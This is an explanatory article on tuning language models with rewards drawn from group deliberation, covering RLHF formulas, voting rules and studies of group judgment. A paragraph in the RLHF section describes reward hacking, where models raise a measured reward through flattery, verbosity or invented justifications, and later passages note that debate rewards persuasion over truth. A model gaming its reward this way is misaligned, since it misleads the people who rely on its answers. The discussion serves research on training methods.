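# Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of collective reasoning

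## What would change if a group's reasoning, rather than individual ratings, supplied the reward?

Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of collective reasoning is a family of methods for tuning language models. The reward, the number that training is meant to increase, comes from a group's conclusion about an answer after the members have discussed it, argued over it or rated it under a rule designed to find agreement between opposing camps. The group can be made up of people, models or both. Researchers have trained models with only some of these methods, and the rest are still designs.

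The usual practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), builds its reward from many comparisons between answers, each made by a person working alone. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language models. It is useful there because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But the people making these comparisons don't hear each other's reasons, which matters most on questions where they disagree. For example, a commuter and a shopkeeper may rate an answer about road tolls differently, and each may know something that would change the other's mind.

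### How RLHF works

A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate before the feedback stage.

The model answers the same prompt several times. Researchers call the model under training a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. It samples from these probabilities, so its answers usually differ. A contractor then ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair gives one preference label, which records which of the two answers the contractor preferred. The label is a relative judgment. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from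 Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

People cannot rate every answer that training will produce, so the next step fits a reward model to stand in for them. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, ties these numbers to human choices:

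P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A. exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the scores are equal, P is one half. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which in Lambert's derivation amounts to minimising the average of −log P over those choices.

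In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, y is an answer that π produces, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference policy π₀ is the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved away from it: over answers drawn from π, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of moving. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert.

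An invented example shows how the formulas handle disagreement. Suppose the prompt is "Should my city charge drivers to enter the centre?" and only two answers exist. Answer A recommends the charge, while answer B explains who would gain and who would pay but recommends nothing. The reference policy gives B four times out of five. When 100 people each compare the two answers on their own, 73 prefer A.

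The best-fitting score gap is about 1, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. A gap of 2 would predict 88 votes for A and fit the labels worse. With scores of 0 for B and 1 for A, the exact solution to the objective multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, A gets a weight of 0.2 × exp(2), about 1.48, and B keeps 0.8, so the probability of A rises from 20% to 65%. Always giving A would raise the average reward to 1, but subtracting the penalty of about 0.80 would leave 0.20, the same as making no change. The 65% mixture earns 0.41 after the penalty. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the probability of A passes 99.9%, although the raters split 73 to 27.

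Developers accept the KL penalty's drawbacks because the reward model only approximates the true reward, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as any behaviour that increases the measured reward while decreasing the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for models that collect reward without doing what the designers intended, and lists long-windedness, flattery and invented justifications among the symptoms. The KL penalty is a weak defence against reward hacking. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in the score from the trusted "gold" model that represented the true reward.

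How far a policy can usefully move from its reference policy also depends on the number of labels used to train its reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger model in place of human raters. The gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. A group verdict costs more than an individual rating, so the same budget buys fewer of them. By this result, having fewer labels justifies a smaller departure from the reference policy.

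RLHF is a strong baseline. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The preferences also carried over to new raters from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their labellers, and the models predicted the other labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers in the training data.

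Yet the same contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in values, but the reward model receives both in the same form. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe fitting the reward model as an implicit and rather opaque way of combining people's preferences. Taking a majority vote first loses more information, because a 51 to 49 split and a unanimous choice produce the same label. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), training on aggregated labels rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not people agree.

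In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) question an earlier assumption that each person has a preference which a label can measure. They mention a minority of economists who hold that individual preferences are always part of larger social relations, a view that RLHF leaves out. If those economists are right, the rating someone gives alone at a screen may differ from the one they would stand by after talking to others.

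### Rewards from models and programs

Two variants change the source of the reward but keep most of the method. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the labeller. Conitzer and colleagues describe the best-known form, Constitutional AI, in which a feedback model reads a prompt, two answers and some written principles. The probability it gives to each answer becomes training data for the reward model. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy then inherits the feedback model's blind spots and biases.

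Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. The program's output is the reward. Because the program checks only the answer, a lucky guess with made-up reasoning receives the same reward as a sound derivation, as Wang and colleagues point out.

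A common algorithm for such training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The "group" here is a batch of answers that one model gives to one prompt, each produced without seeing the others. GRPO subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely. Lambert notes that many teams have switched off the KL penalty entirely in the move from RLHF to RLVR.

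### One contested prompt, five rewards

Collective reasoning, in the strict sense, is a process in which participants exchange reasons or respond to one another before they reach a verdict, which may be a statement, a choice, a ranking or a score. Pooling independent ratings does not meet this definition, even when the raters are assigned to groups. For *SIPO* (2025), a project on image-generating models, twelve annotators in three groups of four compared pairs of outputs, each working alone. The final label was the majority of the three groups' majority votes. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, two annotators also began separately, but they reasoned together when their labels diverged, discussing the case until they reached a consensus.

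We can now apply five sources of reward to the question about the city charge. Suppose 70 of the 100 raters live in the centre and 30 drive in from outside. As before, all figures are invented.

Under **separate ratings**, 67 residents and 6 commuters favour A, so it wins by 73 to 27. This is RLHF as described above, and training moves the policy towards recommending the charge.

With **ratings weighted by cross-group approval**, each rater also marks whether each answer is helpful on its own. The 73 people who prefer A find it helpful, and nobody else does. A total of 69 people find B helpful, 45 residents and 24 commuters. A bridging score is high only when people who usually disagree both approve of an answer. A crude version takes the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which is 20% for A and 64% for B. The reward now goes to B, although more people approve of A. Reinforcement learning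 from community feedback (RLCF), a proposal to reward text that raters with differing views are likely to find helpful, uses a related but more refined statistical score.

The reward could come from **a vote after discussion**. A jury of seven residents and three commuters initially favors A by 7 to 3. One commuter explains that the hospital's cleaners begin work before the first bus runs. Three residents who had not known this change sides, so B wins by 6 to 4. The reward now reflects information that most of the jurors lacked when they judged alone. However, the final count would be the same if the three residents had simply deferred to a confident speaker.

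In a judged debate, one copy of a model argues for A and another for B, and each answers the other's points in front of a judge, who may be a person or a third model. If the judge picks A, the first copy might receive a reward of 1 and the second −1. This directly trains the model to persuade that judge, and experiments are needed to find out whether the more persuasive answers also tend to be true.

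Suppose the reward is **agreement among model samples**, and the policy answers a prompt ten times, giving B eight times and A twice. The reward is 1 for an answer that matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives each B an advantage of +0.5 and each A an advantage of −2. B is reinforced because the model already favoured it, without any judgment from outside the model. Real answers to such a prompt would also vary in wording, so the designers would need a rule for deciding when two answers agree.

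Only the discussion and the debate meet the strict definition, but the other methods are useful comparisons. Separate ratings are the baseline that any new method has to improve on. Cross-group approval is meant to find an answer both camps can accept, which people also hope to get from discussion, but it doesn't require the camps to talk to each other. Agreement among samples becomes collective reasoning once the samples are agents that read and revise one another's answers, and independent sampling is then the natural control. If ten independent samples do as well as ten agents in conversation, the conversation used more computation without improving the result.

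### Where a group verdict enters training

The smallest change to existing practice is to let the group write the preference label and train the reward model on it as if it came from one person. *Cheems* works this way, but its annotators discuss only what the written guidelines require and leave personal judgment aside. Serious disagreements that they cannot resolve go to the data teams and finally to the algorithm's developers. This procedure suits a project that aims for consistent labels, but it would be ill-suited to finding out what a divided public wants.

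Conitzer and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). A jury, rather than one evaluator, ranks the answers to a prompt. An explicit aggregation rule merges the rankings, and the reward model trains on the merged list. Their alternative applies the rule after reward modelling. A model predicts how people with various characteristics would rate an answer, and the rule combines the predictions for a representative sample into one reward. Neither version requires the jurors to talk to each other, so RLCHF counts as collective reasoning only if they discuss the answers before ranking them. The position paper reports no training run. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, have long examined which rule to choose.

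A verdict can also serve directly as the reward, without a reward model. *Learning to Deliberate* (2025) describes model agents that work together on questions with known answers. Each agent's reward has two parts. The first is the change in the correctness of its own answer. The second compares the group's final decision with and without that agent's input, and is 1 if the input turns a wrong decision into a right one, −1 if it turns a right decision into a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. This second part rewards agents for helping the group, which a reward for individual accuracy would not do. But the group must deliberate over every training example, which is practical for models but not for a citizens' jury.

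The group can instead agree on a rule and let an AI judge apply it. One deliberation can then govern any number of answers, much as in RLAIF. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers behind Constitutional AI chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and that someone must still decide who has input on such a document. The weakness of this approach is that AI judges can interpret the same rule differently. A jury might agree on the principle "explain who bears the cost of a contested policy". One AI judge would prefer B, while another would accept A with an added sentence about commuters, and the jury would never learn which interpretation had shaped the model.

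All three routes change the policy's weights. Much of the evidence that people cite for group judgment comes instead from choosing the best of several finished answers. Suppose the reference policy gives A one time in five, and a panel that always prefers A sees four samples for each user. At least one of the four is A in 59% of cases, and the user then sees A. Without the panel, the figure returns to 20%, because the model's weights have not changed. Conitzer and colleagues include such a design among their proposals. It generates many candidate answers, simulates the votes of a representative population, and returns the winner, with no fine-tuning.

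Best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning are related. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning moved further from the original model than best-of-*n* selection did for the same improvement and the same over-optimisation, but the relation between the reward model's score and the gold score was similar for both. A group that picks well among finished answers is therefore a promising source of reward. Its judgements must still remain reliable during training, when the policy can drift towards whatever the group, or the model standing in for it, wrongly rewards, and produce more of it with every update.

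### Accuracy and legitimacy

Proposals to reward group verdicts have two aims, accuracy and legitimacy, and many combine them without separating the two. Group verdicts may be more accurate because people or models who exchange reasons can notice errors and pool facts that each would miss alone. A model's standards are legitimate, in the sense used here, if the people who live with its behaviour have good reason to accept how those standards were chosen, even if they would have chosen differently. Conitzer and colleagues list three advantages of a principled method for combining feedback. One, more accurate feedback on questions of truth, concerns accuracy. The other two, a fairer system and broader buy-in, are closer to legitimacy.

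Testing accuracy requires an answer that the experimenters know independently of the group. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes a single judge model that writes out a panel discussion before giving its verdict. One part of its training reward subtracts 0.3, the heaviest penalty in that part, when the discussion overturns a correct majority among the first speakers. This is a sensible safeguard for questions with an answer key. Nobody could compute the penalty for the city charge, because without a key, the jury's move from 7–3 for A to 6–4 for B might have corrected an error or introduced one.

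Evidence of legitimacy concerns who took part, whether the people affected were among them, whether participants knew the rule for combining their views, and whether the losing side accepts the result. Three traffic engineers might score highly on a test set and forecast the effects of a charge better than any jury, yet still have no standing to decide how a public chatbot should talk about it. A well-chosen citizens' assembly could produce an answer that surveys show is broadly accepted but that misstates what happened to traffic in other cities.

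The two aims can also call for conflicting designs. Conitzer and colleagues discuss anonymity, the principle that a voting rule treats all voters alike, and observe that developers might have reason to depart from it by giving more weight to experienced evaluators or less to people who merely followed others. Such weights could be an improvement if the aim is to get facts right. Someone who wants an equal say in how the model behaves would see them as a loss, however much they raised the score. Even the question about the charge contains both kinds of problem. A group can be wrong about how much traffic the charge would remove, but traffic counts can't settle whether the cleaners on the early shift ought to pay it.

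## Do people judge better after reasoning together than they do alone?

Basing a reward on a group's verdict makes sense only if the verdict is better than what its members would have reached separately. Researchers can check this when a question has a known answer, and have done so with general-knowledge questions, logic puzzles and disputed training labels. Discussion helps a great deal on some of these tasks and hardly at all on others.

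### What a vote achieves without discussion

The oldest argument for consulting several people is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, and it involves no discussion. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, that probability falls as the group grows, so a single voter is the best jury.

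Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which judges are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 84%, and the whole gain comes from the judges making different mistakes. If all five always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, just like one judge. (Panels of models face the same problem when their errors coincide.)

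Discussion can raise p, because a judge who hears a good reason may drop a wrong answer. But it can also make the judges err together, because they have all heard the same speakers. Suppose discussion raises the accuracy of each of five judges from 70% to 80%. If their errors remain independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If they always agree after discussion, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. That is worse than the 84% they would have reached by voting without discussion, even though each judge has improved. If the judges always agree on some questions and err independently on the rest, discussion improves the majority's accuracy as long as the questions on which they always agree make up less than about 74% of the total.

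Recruiting more people is often a simpler remedy than discussion. Twenty-five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 98% of the time. However, this doesn't work when most people share a misconception. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Discussion could help then, provided that the minority can explain the right answer to the others.

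### Estimating quantities

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) studied group discussion among 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. Then, in groups of five, they discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

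After discussion, people's revised answers had 31% less error than their first ones. But in the 280 groups with complete data, one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten people's. Averaging group answers became more accurate than averaging the same number of people's first answers with three groups, and the advantage grew with four. The average of four agreed answers, from 20 people, had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain this by itself, since it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed. Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average of four group answers was again more accurate than the average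 of the whole auditorium.

Answers converged within each group, which is a concern given the jury arithmetic. But different groups converged on different values, so averaging across groups cancelled much of the error. The agreed answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. For a training reward, these results favour several small juries that deliberate separately over one large jury. A single jury of five would be the cheapest design, but it showed no advantage over averaging five separate answers.

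Results are less consistent when people see one another's answers but not the reasons for them. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to answer factual questions five times each. Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but did not become more accurate as a group. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) describe how members of a crowd that starts out biased shift towards the most common values and may end up agreeing on a figure far from the truth.

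*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found a more favourable result. Group estimates improved when influence was spread evenly through a network, but were more likely to get worse when a central person dominated. To explain why such results conflict, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. It found that the effect of a given pattern of influence also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, which the organisers of a real jury would not know in advance.

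### Solving logic puzzles

Reasoning together helps most on puzzles that most people get wrong alone. In the Wason selection task, four cards show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 10% to 20% of people solved the task alone, compared with 70% to 80% in small groups.

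Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used another puzzle to test whether the most confident member simply gets their way. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

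Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved a puzzle alone and 63% solved it after discussing it in groups of three to five. A majority vote would not have helped, because five independent people who are each right 22% of the time produce a correct majority in about 7% of cases. At least one member had the right answer at the start in 11 of the 22 groups, and all 11 adopted it. In five of them, a single person convinced everyone else. In four, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer although none of their members had started with it. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new versions of the puzzle alone, which means many had learned the reasoning and not just the answer.

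In a related experiment, Trouche and colleagues removed the group and showed people one written argument against their answer. Of 166 people with the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one, and none of the 19 who had been right switched. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that people, even specialists, underestimate how much discussion helps with the Wason task.

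Still, Trouche and colleagues chose puzzles where arguments were most likely to matter. Someone who understands the Linda puzzle can prove the answer in two sentences, but few questions that people ask a chatbot have answers that can be proved so easily.

### Annotators who argue over labels

Data annotation is closer to the work that produces training rewards. In Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues' *MicroTalk* (2016), online workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. Some of the guidelines' rules are surprising. For example, a national official counts as having lived in the country they serve. Without talking to each other directly, workers gave an answer and a written justification, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds.

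Workers who went through all the steps were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. But the first group was already right 66% of the time before reading any opposing argument. More than half of the gain may therefore have come from having to write down a reason, which doesn't require a group.

In the complete system, the first worker to choose each answer had to justify it, and workers saw a counterargument only if someone had already argued for the opposite answer. With the same budget, it reached 84% accuracy on 20 deliberately difficult sentences, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability. The median worker took 25 minutes for the 20 sentences, compared with 15 without arguments. The 84% also depended on selecting workers who wrote more complex explanations. In an early prototype without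 this filter, Drapeau and colleagues found that bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments led to adopt one. In the logic puzzle, by contrast, nobody abandoned the right answer.

In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), pairs of workers who disagreed discussed the question in a live chat. Discussion raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of sentence, while reading one prepared counterargument raised it by 6.8. In a word-association game with up to ten possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, though with only 12 workers. A chat about a sentence took 225 seconds of worker time on average, while reading a counterargument and reconsidering took 14. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for ordinary training data, it may be cheaper to collect more noisy labels. They would keep discussion for the hardest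 tasks, such as building difficult test sets, and for high-stakes decisions.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of discussion from that of a second look. Some workers reconsidered their labels alone, others did so after seeing how their group had voted, and a third set discussed the case in groups of two or three. Only discussion improved accuracy on sentences about where people lived or died. Groups did not simply follow their majorities, since a group with two members against one dissenter adopted the majority's first answer about half the time. The procedure was slow, with four stages of about 15 minutes each, so a worker spent roughly an hour on at most ten disputed cases.

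More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments after reading a debate between two AI models. In the group condition, participants' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and was 62.2% after they discussed it with one another for three to ten minutes. In another condition, each person had the discussion with two models that argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

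Votes did at least as well without any discussion. Carro and colleagues recombined the judgments people had made after reading the debates, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. The three-point lead over discussion means little, because it compares the decisions of groups with the answers of individuals. The lack of any gain from discussion is more informative, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Discussion probably added little because the participants had already read three rounds of argument for each side. In *Cicero*, by contrast, the chat let workers question the other side's reasons.

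### Questions without an answer key

Many contested prompts have no correct label, so an experimenter can only observe whether and how opinions change. The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to an event, usually over a weekend. Participants receive briefing material that sets out competing positions. They discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, without being asked to reach a consensus, and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they fill in the same survey again, privately.

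Fishkin's first full poll, in Manchester in 1994, brought together about 300 people from across Britain to discuss crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the format to have more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss AI chatbots.

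A change of this size shows that many of the first answers were not settled opinions. This is a concern for RLHF because its preference labels, like the first survey's answers, are quick judgments that people make alone. But the change doesn't show that the second answers are more correct. Participants may have responded to new facts, to the way the briefing framed the issue, or to the people at their table. Comparing them with a control group that takes both surveys but skips the event can rule out the week's news as the cause, but it can't show which part of the event changed people's minds. The main reason to prefer the second survey is therefore legitimacy, since people gave those answers after hearing the other side and may be more willing to stand by them.

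The standard objection is group polarisation, in which like-minded people become more extreme after talking to each other. In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie assembled groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberal groups moved further left and the conservative groups further right, and opinions within each group became more alike. This may be because members of a one-sided group mostly hear new arguments for what they already believe, because they want to fit in, or both. A model trained on such verdicts would learn an exaggerated version of whatever view the participants shared.

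Fishkin replies that deliberative polls remove the conditions that produce polarisation. Random assignment mixes people with different views, the briefing gives every group both sides' arguments, moderators keep a few speakers from dominating, and private surveys reduce the pressure to conform. He and his colleagues report that groups in these polls do not consistently move towards the extreme they started nearest to. The reply is persuasive, but it defends only this particular, expensive form of discussion. A company that recruits jurors from its own users, or from one annotation vendor, could easily assemble like-minded groups without noticing. Replacing the human moderator with a model, as in the Habermas Machine, lowers the cost but does not solve the recruitment problem.

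### Which tasks gain from discussion

The best predictor of whether people judge better together than alone is whether someone who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from "intellective" problems, which have a demonstrable solution, to "judgmental" ones, which do not. One correct member is often enough for a group to solve an intellective problem, but on judgmental problems groups tend to adopt whatever most members thought at the start.

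A question's subject matter can lead a group to follow majority rule even when the answer depends only on logic. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, asked Argentine students whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups outperformed individuals on factual arguments (78% to 71%) and on arguments about abortion (77% to 67%). The groups' answers on factual arguments best fitted the rule that one correct member is enough for the group to be correct, while majority rule was a better fit for their answers on abortion. Since 92% of those students supported abortion rights, most groups probably had few dissenters, if any.

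Even on the factual arguments, a lone correct member prevailed only 27% of the time. Most of the failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, which can mislead many people at once. The yes-or-no format may also have contributed. Trouche and colleagues point out that a person can answer such a question correctly by luck, and someone who guessed has no argument to offer. Preference labels can also be right by luck, so projects that want deliberated labels should collect each person's reasons before the discussion starts. *MicroTalk* suggests that this step alone improves accuracy.

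Clear criteria also help groups reach agreement. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups were less likely to settle a case when members attributed their disagreement to vague definitions, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Workers could also mark a case as "irresolvable", an option that ordinary preference labelling lacks. Preference labels record mistakes and differences in values in the same form, and a short discussion could help to separate them. If people still disagree after the discussion, a single label is a poor way to record their judgments, even when one side has a majority.

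Discussion is slow, so it would help to know in advance which cases need it. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to predict, before any discussion, whether others would agree with their label. The predictions were 61% accurate on the sentences about where people lived or died, compared with 50% for guessing. They were no better than chance on a second task, spotting sarcasm in product reviews. For subjective material, a project would have to collect several independent ratings first and then send the cases where raters disagree to discussion.

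## How can a group's judgments be combined into one reward?

People often still disagree after discussing a question, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. An aggregation rule turns the group's judgments into that number. Every method of training on human feedback contains such a rule, even if the developers never chose one, and the rule can determine which answer the model learns to give.

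### The voting rule inside RLHF

In the earlier question about the city charge, answer A recommends the charge and answer B explains its effects. We can add a third answer, C, that recommends against it. Of five imaginary raters, three rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

In this example, five raters rank three answers. Three raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the answer that wins every pairwise vote. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, picks B instead. Each rater gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, so B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. B wins because nobody ranks it last, while two raters rank A last.

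RLHF gives the same ranking as Borda here. If the raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. Reinforcement learning then magnifies B's lead. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 would produce a policy that gives B about 95% of the time.

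*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof that the fitted scores rank answers in Borda order. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts an answer will win must equal the share it actually wins, which is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. An answer's predicted share rises with its score, so the scores must follow the same order as the actual shares, which is the Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

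Borda is a respectable rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics complain that this rewards blandness, but for a contested question about road charges, B may well be the better answer. However, developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule, and small changes to the data can distort that rule or replace it with another.

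One such change is to take a majority vote on each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice. A then wins both of its contests, so the reward model ranks it first. This ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders answers by the number of pairwise majorities they win. The same five people's opinions would now train a model to recommend the charge.

Paraphrases can change the result too. Suppose the sample contains four differently worded versions of A, and raters are evenly split between them. Each version wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so all four now score higher than B, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone must still decide how to measure closeness.

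A reward model can violate even a unanimous preference. Real reward models score all answers with one set of parameters, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the best fit can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

### How reward models treat contested answers

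Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, with three to five annotators for each pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. These percentages exclude pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

Few of these disagreements seemed to come from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample by cause and found that answer length contributed to 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Other common causes were formatting and prompts that people could reasonably read in two ways.

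The reward models that they trained on these labels barely distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. In one model, which predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale, the scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and a 66% chance when most of them had called the pair a tie.

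Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model that predicts a spread of ratings for each answer was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Labels from discussion groups would have the same problem if each group reported only the winner of its vote.

### Choosing the rule deliberately

RLCHF, proposed by Conitzer and colleagues, makes the aggregation rule an explicit part of training. The rule can merge a jury's rankings before the reward model is trained or combine predicted ratings afterwards.

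The developers would still have to choose the rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, here with the answers renamed X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X | Y | X |

Under Borda, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, looks at the pairwise majorities. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so the majorities run in a circle. The rule discards the narrowest of them, and Y wins. All three are standard voting rules, and each would train a different model. (The Habermas Machine also has to merge rankings, and uses a ranked voting rule to choose among draft statements.)

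When the rule comes after reward modelling, the reward for answer y to prompt x is:

r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

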